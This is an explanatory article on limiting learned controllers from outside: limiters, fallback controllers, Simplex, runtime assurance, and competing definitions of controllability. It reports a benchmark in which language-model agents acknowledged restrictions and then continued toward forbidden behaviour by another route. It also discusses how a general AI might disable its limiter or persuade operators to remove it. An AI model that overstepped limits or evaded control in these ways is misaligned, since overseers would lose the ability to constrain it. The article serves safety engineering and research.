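# AI controllability: limiting the actuator commands of learned controllers from outside

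## What is a learned controller, and why limit it from outside?

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands. Examples include a thermostat, an airliner's autopilot, and the software that sets the fan speed in a cooling tower. For most of the history of automation, engineers wrote controllers by hand, as rules or equations that a colleague could read and question. In a growing number of machines, the controller is now a neural network, a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, called weights, are set during training. Such a learned controller may perform very well, but nobody can check that every command it might give is harmless.

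Engineers have therefore looked for ways to intervene from outside the controller. Controllability here means that an external agent, human or technical, can intervene in an AI system's functioning. One such agent is the limiter, a component that checks each command before it reaches the machinery and passes, changes or replaces it.

### One trip round the loop

A vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle in its lane. Sensors measure the vehicle's speed and its distance to the obstacle. The controller uses these measurements to output an acceleration command between −6 m/s² (hard braking) and +3 m/s². The command goes to the actuators, the devices that turn it into a physical effect, which here are the brakes and the motor. They change the speed and position of the moving vehicle, which is the physical process being controlled. The sensors then measure again,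 and the controller gives its next command 0.1 seconds after the last one.

Control engineers compress all this into three equations. In the notation of Fink, Adiego and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, a review from the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, they read:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, t)  yₜ = h(xₜ, t)  uₜ = κ(rₜ, yₜ, t)

Here x is the state of the physical process, u the command, y the measurement and r the target. The function f describes how the process moves from one time step to the next, h describes what the sensors register, and κ is the controller.

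The equations form a feedback loop, which causes much of the difficulty. Each command changes the state, which changes the next measurement and therefore the next command. Brief, mild acceleration does no damage by itself, but it may start a sequence that leaves the vehicle going too fast and too close to whatever is ahead. Judging a command therefore requires knowing the state in which the controller gives it.

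### What training replaces

A hand-written controller for the vehicle might be a short table that gives a braking force for each combination of speed and distance, with every entry chosen for a reason. More ambitious designs compute each command from a physical model and include the safety constraints in the calculation, so the guarantees are built in. A neural network can work without an explicit model because it learns from recorded or simulated data, and it can approach optimal performance where the older methods struggle. Fink and colleagues list several projects at CERN, including a network that imitates a model-based controller for cooling towers and another that learned by trial and error to steer a particle beam.

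The choice of training data takes the place of a written statement of what a learned controller should do, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of an ISO/IEC technical report. An inspector who wants to know why the vehicle brakes late on a wet road therefore has no line of the design to consult. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe what remains as the hope that a system that works on its training examples will also work on similar ones. Training may set millions or billions of weights, and an inspector cannot learn from any of them how similar a new case must be for the controller to work.

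### Why testing does not settle the matter

If the vehicle's controller took in only distance and speed, an engineer could test it on a very fine grid of values. This isn't feasible with camera input. Even for a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, the number of possible images has more than 24,000 digits. Testing two neighbouring points also doesn't establish how the network behaves between them, because a very small change in the input can greatly change the output. Researchers usually demonstrate this with deliberate attacks, but Fink and colleagues note that sensor noise can have the same effect. With ordinary software, a tester can follow the program's structure and pick cases for each branch, but most trained networks have no structure that matches the problem in this way.

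Testing alone is an impractical way to show that catastrophic failures are rare enough. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, Bloomfield and Rushby put the chance of another *n* hours without failure at about even. The standard for catastrophic failures in commercial aircraft is roughly one in 10⁹ hours, which would take about 115,000 years to demonstrate by testing alone, or more than a century with a thousand copies running at once. Regulators can certify aircraft because engineers understand how the critical parts work and can argue that they contain no faults, so a modest amount of testing provides much more assurance. Engineers have little such understanding of learned controllers, and this is a greater obstacle to certifying them the same way than any shortage of test hours.

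Conditions can also change after testing ends. Data drift occurs when the inputs in operation differ from those in training. The seasons can cause it, and so can a replacement sensor with a slightly different voltage offset. Retraining is the obvious remedy, but the Bureau of Indian Standards report explains that data added to reduce one risk can disturb what the network had learned about another, and the two can't be tested separately. After enough rounds of retraining, the earlier test results no longer describe the controller in the vehicle.

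A mathematical proof can cover a whole region of inputs at once, and proof tools can handle networks with tens of thousands of units if they treat the network by itself. But *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery controller, points out that a property of the isolated network does not establish that the closed loop stays safe. Tools that follow the loop step by step accumulate approximation errors and have to stop after a finite time. *Vancomycert* is one of the few attempts at a guarantee without a time limit.

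*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents a new tool that took half a second to certify a cruise controller with five layers of 20 units over a five-second period. Neither this tool nor any of the five others in the comparison produced a certificate for a small drone with twelve state variables, even though its network is still tiny by current standards.

Akinwande and colleagues also tried an emergency braking system very similar to the vehicle above, with a speed, a distance to a stopped obstacle, and a network that works from artificial camera images. Earlier researchers had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and had neither proved 3,868 of them safe nor shown them to fail. Akinwande and colleagues settled 1,116 of these, leaving 2,752 undecided.

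Simple mechanics was enough to settle nearly all of the cells. The network's output cannot go below zero braking, and drag slows the vehicle slightly, so some cells are safe even if the network never brakes. This argument would hold for any other network in the same place, because it doesn't rely on anything this one learned.

### The case for a limiter outside

If physics can show that certain states are safe whatever the controller outputs, a limiter can enlarge that set of states by restricting which commands reach the brakes. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a limiter as a function that takes the current state and the controller's command and returns the command the actuators receive. The returned command has to keep the state within the safety constraints and, as far as that allows, stay close to the controller's command. Most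 of the time the limiter should pass the command unchanged. An intervention is an occasion when it changes or replaces the command.

Names for this component include safety filter, guard, gate and run time assurance mechanism. Whatever the name, it does not depend on how the controller works inside. The limiter does not have to drive well, save fuel or keep passengers comfortable, so it can be small enough for engineers to write down its requirements, read its code and prove things about it. Verifying it gets no harder when the network grows, and according to Hobbs and colleagues, the verification does not have to be repeated when the network changes. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that counts as safe while it stays inside a fixed block of airspace. AI may fly it in any manner within that block, while a conventional navigation system checks its position and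 a conventional guidance system takes over at the boundary.

The controller being limited can also be a human, whose behavior no one has formally verified. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare.

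The case for limiting a controller from outside looks even stronger for the largest networks. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) consider vehicles and robots that incorporate language and vision models, and find that formally verifying such models directly runs into severe problems of scale and specification. They propose verifying the parts whose correctness can be specified, and keeping a monitor and a simple verified controller on standby at run time.

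In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) identify the conditions under which a safety argument about the limiter still holds when the controller changes. The learned controller must reach the actuators only through the limiter, the limiter must admit only safe commands, and a certified fallback must be available.

A common design, in which the limiter tests proposals one at a time and the controller may try again after each rejection, breaks the condition on admitted commands. If the limiter wrongly admits 5% of bad proposals and its errors are independent, the probability that it admits at least one is 40% after ten bad proposals and 92% after fifty. The controller doesn't have to be malicious for this to happen, because repeated attempts are enough. Independence from the controller is therefore possible, but the designer has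 to ensure it.

A controller still has to work well even when it has a limiter. Hobbs and colleagues present the limiter as a supplement to confidence in the controller. If the limiter intervenes every few seconds, a system meant for emergencies is in effect controlling the vehicle.

### What has to be true of the vehicle

A limiter sits between the learned controller and the vehicle's brakes and motor. Every 0.1 seconds, it receives a proposed acceleration from the controller and sends an acceleration command to the brakes and motor. Whether the limiter works depends on some facts about the vehicle and its surroundings that careful coding cannot supply.

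Someone must be able to describe the harm in physical terms. The vehicle's state is its distance *d* to the obstacle, in metres, and its speed *v*, in metres per second. The command is an acceleration *u* between −6 and +3 m/s². The harm is a collision, so *d* must stay above zero. Many industrial hazards have this form. Fink and colleagues, for example, use a temperature that must never exceed 60°C. Other harms do not have this form. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews. A car can do that without touching anything, and no bound on acceleration would describe what went wrong.

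The safe set contains only the states from which some available command can still keep the vehicle off the obstacle indefinitely. At 20 m/s and one metre from the obstacle, the vehicle will hit it in 0.05 seconds, before the next command is due, so this state is outside the set even though no collision has happened yet. At the same speed, a distance of 500 metres is plainly inside. The boundary between these distances depends on how the vehicle brakes, and finding it takes an approximate physical model.

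The limiter also needs an up-to-date estimate of the state. The vehicle travels two metres between commands, and a distance reading that is half a second old is wrong by ten metres. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in machines that act on the world, lists fresh state estimates with justified error bounds among a safety filter's requirements. On a real road, the state estimate may be the limiter's weakest point, since recognising an obstacle often takes a learned perception system, which has all the difficulties of a learned controller.

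Finally, there must be something safe to put in place of a bad command. For the vehicle this is the fallback controller, a simple and well-understood controller that takes over when the limiter overrides the learned one. It commands −6 m/s² until the vehicle stops, then holds it there. Other machines may need a different fallback. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so it may have to circle in clear airspace, and cutting the power suits some industrial equipment but ruins other kinds. The vehicle's fallback is safe only with respect to the obstacle ahead, since traffic behind may run into a car that brakes to a halt. It also works only from inside the safe set, because full braking that starts too late reduces the speed of the impact but does not prevent it.

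## What does it mean to call an AI system controllable?

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define controllability in ISO/IEC 22989, their 2022 vocabulary of AI terms, as the property of an AI system that lets an external agent intervene in its functioning. Their short technical specification *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) develops the idea and leaves open whether a person or a machine is in charge.

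In the specification, "controller" means this external agent, but a control engineer would use the word for the neural network in the vehicle. The term "external agent" is safer because it avoids this ambiguity.

### The two conditions

ISO/IEC requires a controllable system to present its state to an external agent well enough for that agent to control it, and to accept and carry out the agent's instructions, so that its state changes. Neither condition requires insight into the network. The state may consist of internal parameters, but observable characteristics are enough. For the vehicle approaching a stationary obstacle, these are the distance *d* and the speed *v*. ISO/IEC therefore considers controllability important for AI systems whose behaviour nobody can fully explain or verify, and calls it a technical prerequisite of human oversight.

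"State" also has a different meaning in the specification than in the control equations, where the vehicle's state is a pair of continuously varying numbers. In the specification, a state is one of several phases of operation, such as driving under the learned controller, braking under the limiter, or standing still, and the designer decides where one phase ends and the next begins. ISO/IEC recommends that each state should be meaningful for the system's task, last long enough to test, be visible to qualified people through logs or similar means, and be reachable through a defined set of operations.

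A safe state has no unwanted consequences and does not lead to any or to a loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, including any state whose safety is uncertain. An out-of-control state is an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for feasible instructions or cannot execute them, for example because a communication link has broken or an attacker has gained access. Because the instructions must be feasible, a vehicle whose brakes can deliver at most 6 m/s² is not out of control just because it fails to brake at 10 m/s².

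The phrase "lead to" is ambiguous, because whether a state leads to harm depends on what gives the next commands. At 20 m/s and 500 metres from the obstacle, the vehicle will crash if the network never brakes, but will stop easily if something else brakes in time. The safe set avoids this ambiguity because it depends only on which commands are available.

### The limiter as an external agent

An external agent can intervene only at a control point, a part of the system's interface where someone or something can apply a control. A control point might be a software function, a physical switch or a component that receives signals. The control points available for a particular purpose make up the span of control.

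The controller's equation, uₜ = κ(rₜ, yₜ, t), shows the possible points of intervention in the vehicle. A passenger can change the target r by choosing a lower cruising speed. An engineer can replace the weights inside κ, and a technician can disconnect a faulty sensor that supplies y. The limiter's span of control for avoiding a collision is a single signal, the acceleration command u.

Limiting actuator commands is therefore one of several forms of intervention. Its advantage is that it acts on the command, which is the only way a fault earlier in the loop can do physical harm. A new target does not help if the network responds to it wrongly, and new weights take far too long to prepare when the obstacle is two seconds away. ISO/IEC takes its notion of control from engineering, where control means monitoring the output, comparing it with what was expected, and correcting it if the two differ.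 The limiter does this to the network's output ten times a second. In describing the specification's purpose, BSI, the British standards body, mentions using external control to keep automated systems "within functional safety limits", which is close to what a limiter does.

The limiter does not act on the network, which goes on computing commands and accepts no instructions from the limiter. If the AI system is the network alone, it fails the second condition. ISO/IEC resolves this by treating a controllable AI system as a system of systems, in which one part provides the AI and another provides the controllability. The AI part does not control itself, and the other part is its external agent, even if both run in the same vehicle. This larger system includes the brakes and motor, which do accept the limiter's commands.

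On this view, controllability is a property of the whole assembled system. The same network can be installed in one vehicle that is controllable and another that isn't, so a supplier who sells only the network cannot promise controllability.

### The rank test, and a vehicle that cannot stop

Control theory has an older definition, under which a system is controllable if some sequence of commands can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. The mathematician Rudolf Kalman developed the idea around 1960, together with a simple test for linear systems, whose equations have the form ẋ = Ax + Bu.

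For the vehicle, x consists of the distance *d* and the speed *v*. Speed eats up distance, and the command changes the speed:

ḋ = −v  v̇ = u

The matrix A therefore has the rows (0, −1) and (0, 0), and B is the column (0, 1). Kalman's test puts B and the product AB side by side:

```
            ⎡ 0   −1 ⎤
[ B  AB ] = ⎣ 1    0 ⎦
```

The first column gives the direct effect of a command, which changes the speed but does not immediately change the distance. The second gives the indirect effect, since the change in speed then changes the distance. The determinant is 0 × 0 − (−1) × 1 = 1. Because it is not zero, the columns are independent and the matrix has rank 2, the same as the number of state variables, so the vehicle is controllable.

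If the vehicle is 20 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 20 m/s, it needs a deceleration of v²/2d = 10 m/s² to stop in time, but its brakes can deliver only 6 m/s². After 20 metres of full braking, it hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 6 × 20) ≈ 12.6 m/s, or about 46 km/h. The matrix is the same as it was at 500 metres, because none of its entries depends on the distance, the speed or the strength of the brakes. Kalman's test assumes that commands can be as large as necessary. For example, stopping from 20 m/s within one metre would take a deceleration of 200 m/s², about twenty times the acceleration of gravity.

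The test also leaves out the obstacle. Even with braking limited to 6 m/s², the equations let the vehicle stop 13.3 metres beyond the obstacle and then reverse back to the near side, so it can reach any stopping place. A definition that considers only where the vehicle ends up does not rule out this route.

The test can also fail for a vehicle that a limiter could protect. Suppose the obstacle is another moving car, and treat that car's speed as a third state variable. The vehicle's commands don't affect that speed, so the new matrix still has rank 2, but the test now requires rank 3. A limiter could still keep the vehicle at a safe distance without controlling the other car's speed, provided there is a known limit to how hard that car can brake. Passing Kalman's test is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a limiter to work.

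Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, apply control theory to generative models, which produce text, images or other data. They describe such a model as a hierarchy of dynamical systems running on different time scales, and propose feedback controllers that correct its internal states while it generates, without retraining. Informally, they call AI controllable if it reliably shows specified acceptable behaviour and consistently avoids undesirable behaviour. Their definition therefore requires the system to behave acceptably, whereas the ISO/IEC definition requires only that someone can intervene. Their corrections can also be applied inside the model, while a limiter needs only the finished command.

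The main premise of limiting a learned controller's actuator commands from outside is that people can make a system dependable without a complete account of how it behaves. Control engineers did this with jet engines and chemical reactors by measuring a few relevant quantities and correcting them as they went.

### Three hard cases for the definition

The vehicle at 20 metres is also a problem for the ISO/IEC definition. If the limiter first intervenes at that distance, the vehicle crashes even though both conditions hold. The sensors measure the distance and speed accurately, and the brakes carry out the −6 m/s² command at once. In the specification's terms, the vehicle's state is unsafe, because it leads to a collision, but not out of control, because the vehicle is following the limiter's commands.

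Neither condition includes a deadline. The specification's introduction mentions time only as part of an ideal, in which the transfer of control for an intervention stays within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity. The first condition could imply a deadline when the sensors cause the delay, since a distance reading that arrives too late does not let anyone control the vehicle. But if the sensors are prompt and the limiter's designer set the braking distance too short, the fault is in the external agent, and the vehicle was as controllable as it could be. The late intervention still has some value, because the impact carries only 40% of the energy it would have had at 20 m/s.

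A switch that can only cut the power meets the definition. ISO/IEC gives a switch as an example of a control point, and an operator who can see the vehicle and turn it off meets both conditions. If springs apply the brakes when the power fails, as in a lift, the vehicle stops. If the brakes need power to work, the vehicle coasts on at nearly 20 m/s and covers 60 metres in about three seconds. It can no longer execute any instruction, so the operator has used the only control point to put it into an out-of-control state.

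In the third case, an operator watches the distance shrink on a screen and presses a brake button that has no effect. The first condition holds but the second fails, so this operator cannot control the vehicle. An operator's command may also have no effect because the limiter overrides it, for example when the operator orders the vehicle forward and the limiter keeps it at a standstill in front of the obstacle. Both are external agents, but only the limiter can intervene. The definition requires the agent to be authorised, but doesn't specify which agent takes priority when two authorised agents' commands conflict. A claim that a system is controllable is therefore incomplete unless it states who can control it and for what purpose.

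### When the system has to yield

*Position* (Li, Feng and Sun, May 2026), a paper about software agents built on language models, focuses mainly on ignored instructions. It calls such a system controllable if explicit signals can reliably interrupt, override, redirect or constrain it while it runs, and if it remains useful without them. The word "reliably" makes this definition much more demanding than the ISO/IEC one. The paper lists five properties that a controllable system needs, and each has a counterpart in the vehicle.

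| Property | Requirement in Li and colleagues | Counterpart in the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Higher-priority signals override the ordinary task | The limiter's command replaces the network's |
| Interruptibility | An unsafe course of action stops in time | At 20 m/s, full braking starts at least 33.3 metres from the obstacle |
| Runtime enforceability | Control binds the system in operation, beyond what training encourages | The network has no other route to the brakes |
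| Persistence | The system does not soon forget or bypass a control | The limiter checks every command, every 0.1 seconds |
| Auditability | People can inspect control decisions | The limiter records each intervention |

Interruptibility adds a deadline, which the ISO/IEC conditions lack. A limiter that acts too late fails this requirement, as does a power switch that leaves the vehicle coasting.

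Li and colleagues tested whether existing agents yield to restrictions, using 900 risky tasks, 150 in each of six categories. Each task combined an objective with a safety or control condition and a behaviour that the agent should not complete. A run counted as a failure if the agent carried on towards the forbidden behaviour. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in OpenClaw, a framework that lets a language model operate software tools, failed on 63% of the tasks. Publicly available safety add-ons reduced this to 58%, and an automated system for selecting the agent's skills to 59%. For tasks that involved gathering information about internal systems, the failure rate was at least 90% in all three set-ups. Agents often acknowledged the restriction, added cautionary language and then continued by another route.

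The researchers gave each task to the agent as a prompt, so the experiment largely measures whether a model obeys a restriction it has read. That is a good reason to put a limit where the learned part cannot affect whether it applies, but it does not show how well such a limit would perform. Li and colleagues propose an architecture with a binding control layer but did not test it, and their benchmark does not include robots or other machines that act physically.

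### Can anyone fully control an advanced AI?

Yampolskiy (2020) is much more pessimistic, arguing in *On Controllability of AI* that nobody can fully control an advanced AI. He asks how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence, and he deliberately takes the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. His example at the other extreme is a fixed program that plays noughts and crosses, which people can verify from its source code and which he considers fully controllable.

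Yampolskiy illustrates four kinds of control with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, the car doesn't wait for an order and stops at a gym because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout. Explicit control allows people to give foolish or malicious orders, while delegated control means they are no longer in charge. Yampolskiy concludes that neither provides both control and safety.

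The vehicle's fallback controller is a very pure form of explicit control. It endangers the traffic behind the vehicle, which is the same defect as in Yampolskiy's highway example.

Yampolskiy's larger conclusion is harder to apply to simpler systems. He reasonably chooses the hardest case because a solution to it would also cover the easier ones. But a proof that nobody can control a self-improving superintelligence would not settle whether a limiter can control a braking network with fixed weights, and he leaves the average and easy cases to later work. He also holds that partial safety has no value where human survival is at stake, whereas engineers routinely accept a small, stated probability of failure, as in aviation.

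Yampolskiy's argument applies more strongly to systems that can affect the limits placed on them. He classes shut-off mechanisms and restricted environments as capability control, and reports general agreement that such measures are temporary at best against a superintelligence. A network whose only output is an acceleration cannot disable the limiter or persuade an operator to remove it, but a more general AI might be able to do both. The dispute is unsettled even for more general AI. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that a claim of impossibility covers every design anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it.

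### What drivers and users can do

In the car industry, "controllability" usually refers to the driver. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, uses the word for people's ability to avert harm once a hazardous event has begun. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, list its four classes from most to least controllable: C0 (controllable in general), C1 (simply controllable), C2 (normally controllable) and C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable).

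Engineers combine this class with the severity of the possible injuries and the probability of being in the situation. This gives either an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D the strictest, or the label QM (quality management), which carries no such safety requirement. For the most severe injuries in the most common situations, the level is B if the event is simply controllable, C if it is normally controllable and D if it is difficult or impossible to control.

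This class can differ from controllability in the ISO/IEC sense. A lane-keeping system may justify class C1 because the driver can easily overpower its weak motor by turning the wheel, even if its software accepts no instructions. A well-designed off switch does not improve the class if the car swerves before the driver can reach the switch. Abbaspour and colleagues expect greater automation to move some systems to stricter levels, because drivers will be less able to help.

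Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a hands-off steering feature that activates when it shouldn't. The ISO 26262 analysis gives the safety goal a QM label because the driver remains responsible for the car, even though the driver may have just taken both hands off the wheel. The researchers also assessed the feature under ISO 21448, which covers hazards from systems that have no fault but perform inadequately. They found a scenario that could cause severe injuries but that a driver could normally control.

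Another standard, ISO/IEC 25059, lists "user controllability" as part of an AI system's usability. ISO/IEC says the two concepts differ in emphasis. User controllability concerns the interface through which someone exercises control, while controllability in the 2024 specification concerns the functions that make control possible. A clearly labelled stop button could do well on user controllability but would fail on controllability if it were not connected. A limiter that works without buttons or a display provides a control function but no user interface.

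A standard for AI in cars has to deal with several of these meanings at once. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) draws its safety-related properties from ISO/IEC 22989 but takes only a subset of the properties there, so controllability can be in the general vocabulary without being a safety-related property for cars. The document also adopts that vocabulary's definitions only where they do not conflict with established safety terms. Controllability is a clear case of such a conflict, so its established safety meaning, the driver's ability to avert harm, would take precedence. An engineer who wants a car's specification to require that a limiter can override the network should therefore state that explicitly, because colleagues could take "controllability" to refer to the driver.

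## What can a limiter do with an unsafe command?

Suppose the vehicle is 36 metres from the stationary obstacle, travelling at 20 m/s, and the network outputs +3 m/s², its strongest acceleration. Full braking from 20 m/s takes 33.3 metres, so the vehicle can still stop. But if the motor carries out the command for one 0.1-second cycle, the vehicle will be just under 34 metres away, travelling at 20.3 m/s, and will need 34.3 metres to stop. The command is therefore unsafe, and the limiter has to send something to the actuators before the cycle ends.

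### Six possible responses

The limiter can pass the command unchanged, but here the vehicle would then hit the obstacle at about 2 m/s even if full braking began in the next cycle. To decide whether passing a command is acceptable, the limiter must predict the next state, but it does not need to establish that the command is good. Sha (2008) argues in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that a machine can safely execute a command whose correctness nobody can determine, as long as the machine can recover from the resulting state.

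Clipping replaces any command beyond a fixed bound with the bound. It requires only the bound, not the vehicle's state. Hobbs and colleagues describe a hard version, which leaves commands inside the range unchanged, and a smooth version, which removes the corner at the bound but slightly alters commands inside the range. If the range is −1 to 1 and the smoothing function is the hyperbolic tangent, a command of 0.5 becomes 0.46. If the limiter clips the vehicle's acceleration to +1 m/s² and the network keeps commanding +3, the vehicle hits the obstacle after 1.7 seconds at nearly 22 m/s. A fixed bound is the same whether the obstacle is 36 metres away or 500, so a bound strict enough to prevent this collision would also keep the vehicle from ever driving.

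The limiter can also send the safe command nearest to the network's, which here is about +1.96 m/s². To find it, the limiter needs the current state and an approximate physical model. This command brings the vehicle exactly to the edge of the safe set. From the next cycle on, only full braking is safe, so the limiter sends −6 m/s² until the vehicle stops with no distance to spare. A practical limiter adds a margin and restricts how quickly the vehicle may approach the edge, which spreads the braking over more cycles.

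The search for a nearest safe command can fail. Actuator limits or conflicting constraints may leave no command that satisfies all the constraints, as Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. For some machines, the calculation may also take longer than a control cycle. A limiter that relies on this search therefore needs another command to send when the search has no answer.

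The limiter can avoid the search by switching to the fallback controller. At 36 metres the fallback commands −6 m/s², and if it keeps control for the next 34 cycles, the vehicle stops 2.7 metres short of the obstacle. The limiter only has to verify that the fallback can still succeed from the state where it takes over.

The limiter can switch gradually by sending a weighted average of the two controllers' commands and giving the fallback more weight as danger approaches. With equal weights, commands of +3 and −6 m/s² average to −1.5 m/s², which is too weak near the edge of the safe set, so the fallback has to gain weight early. An average can also be worse than either command. If the network steers left around an obstacle and the fallback steers right, the average is straight ahead. Jäger and colleagues warn that commands can cancel out in this way, and they consider blended controllers hard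 to verify.

Shutting the machine down requires no alternative command, but someone must have established beforehand that the machine is safe without power. The University of York calls such a mechanism an "automated off switch" and gives the example of stock market systems that suspend trading in a share when its values leave a defined range. Assessors can then concentrate on whether the switch detects undesirable behaviour reliably and acts in time. A shutdown also ends the control cycles, so the limiter cannot correct a mistaken shutdown in a later cycle.

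Handing over to a person takes time. If the driver needs two seconds to take over, the vehicle travels 40 metres at its current speed and hits the obstacle before the driver has control. The limiter therefore has to apply another response, usually the fallback, until the person has taken control.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for switching to a fallback is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". It has a complex controller that does the job well but hasn't been verified, a simple, well-understood controller that can keep the machine safe, and decision logic that chooses which one commands the actuators. Sha's doctoral student Crenshaw (2008) describes the design as combining two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

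Sha illustrates the principle with a program that sorts lists. A fast sorting program that nobody has managed to verify runs first. A small verified component lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, then checks in a single pass that the list is in order. If the list is out of order or late, a slow but verified program sorts the items instead. The result is always correct, whatever the unverified program does, and usually fast.

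Nobody can check whether a machine controller's command of +3 m/s² is "correct" the way they can check whether a list is sorted, so the decision logic checks whether the simple controller could still recover after the command. According to Sha, the Boeing 777 works on this principle. Its normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that have been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can stabilise.

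Zheng and colleagues emphasise that the simple controller does not need to be able to do the complex controller's job. The vehicle's fallback controller, for instance, can only bring the vehicle to a stop.

Engineers have to verify how the parts fit together as well as the simple controller itself. Sha lists three properties: faults in the complex controller cannot corrupt the simple one or the switching software, the simple controller runs on time, and it works correctly despite every fault the designers assumed possible. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Nesti, Salamini and colleagues aimed for the first property by dividing one computer into two isolated virtual machines. The neural network runs in one and has no direct access to the motor. The other runs the fallback controller and the monitor, and sends the final command. The monitor also checks that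 the network's output is fresh, so a late command can trigger the switch to the fallback too.

### Why the switch has to come early

When the vehicle is 34 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 20 m/s, it can still stop, because it needs 33.3 metres. Decision logic that tests only the current state therefore passes the network's command to accelerate at 3 m/s². One cycle later, the vehicle is 32 metres away and travelling at 20.3 m/s. The fallback takes over and brakes as hard as it can, but the vehicle still hits the obstacle at 5.3 m/s (19 km/h).

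The logic has to test the state that the command would produce. At 20 m/s, it can pass a command of +3 m/s² only if the vehicle is at least 36.4 metres away. That is three metres more than the plain braking distance, two for the distance covered during the cycle and one for braking from the higher speed.

Nesti and colleagues faced the same problem with a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. They estimated the region from which their simple controller could restore balance, and gave each state an index that rises from 0 at perfect balance to 1 at the region's edge. The monitor switches to the simple controller when the index reaches 1. But a single bad command could carry the pendulum from inside the region to a point beyond recovery, so a guarantee would require predicting the state one step ahead.

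They left this prediction out because they had little computing time to spare and their estimate of the region was very cautious. The problem never occurred in their experiments, but their protection came from the gap between the estimated region and the true one, and they did not know how large that gap was.

Switching too early is also a problem, because it keeps the learned controller out of states it could have handled. The designers of Auto GCAS, the system that rescued the unconscious F-16 pilot, faced the same trade-off with human pilots. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and began a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the aircraft could still avoid the ground.

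### Runtime assurance and the aircraft standard

"Runtime assurance" is a later and broader name. Hobbs and colleagues use it both for Simplex and for limiters that compute the nearest safe command. The standards organisation ASTM International adopted the term for aircraft in its standard F3269. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), covered only unmanned aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is still mainly for unmanned aircraft but may also apply to parts of crewed aircraft and to ground systems. A human may replace either the complex controller or the fallback.

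F3269 keeps the parts of Simplex under other names and adds an input manager, which checks data before the monitor and the fallback use them. It might check, for instance, that a compass heading is between 0 and 360 degrees, since the 32-bit number that stores it can take values in the billions. The standard also requires exactly one source of output at all times, which rules out blending two controllers' commands.

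A runtime assurance system can set two boundaries. Crossing the outer one means the runtime assurance has failed. Crossing the inner one, the trigger threshold, starts a recovery. The space between them has to be large enough for the recovery to succeed, so the designer has to allow time for detecting the problem, selecting a fallback, initialising it, switching to it and completing the manoeuvre.

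The complex controller stays in control unless it crosses the threshold. If it does, a fallback takes over and may bring the aircraft back inside and return control. The fallback may instead keep the aircraft safe but be unable to return control, as when a vehicle stops in front of an obstacle and has to stay there. In the worst case, the aircraft leaves the outer boundary despite the fallback.

An aircraft may need several fallbacks. Climbing avoids the ground but might lead into another aircraft, so F3269 requires a way to prioritise the available manoeuvres, for example by lowest risk. The monitor must also be able to switch from one fallback to another. Jäger and colleagues use several fallback controllers on a ground robot. These can recover from different states, so the learned controller can operate in more states than any single fallback would allow.

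Like Hobbs and colleagues, ASTM does not regard runtime assurance as a substitute for a well-designed complex controller.

### Back-up, restriction or voting

Outside aviation, clause 10.2.1 of the ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469 lists three options for systems with a machine-learning component: a back-up function built without AI, a supervisor that restricts the component to a safe subset of actions, and redundant learned components whose outputs go to a voter or aggregator. Designers can combine these options, though one may be enough.

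The back-up function can be another controller or a "null action" such as cutting the power, so this option includes Simplex and the automated off switch. Restriction includes clipping the command or replacing it with the nearest safe one. The technical report warns that limits which are too simple may constrain the learned component so much that it merely imitates the limiter, leaving no reason to install the component. It also notes that barrier-function approaches typically do not steer a machine back towards safer states. It suggests using them to detect when a conventional controller should take over, which combines restriction with a back-up.

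Voting does not require a safe set or a fallback, but it depends on the learned controllers failing in different situations. If three networks each give a wrong output 1% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two are wrong at once only about 0.03% of the time. But if all three learned from data that lack the same rare situation, they may all fail when it occurs, and the voter will pass the error on. The technical report recommends diversity to reduce this risk, including different development teams, training data, sensors and hardware.

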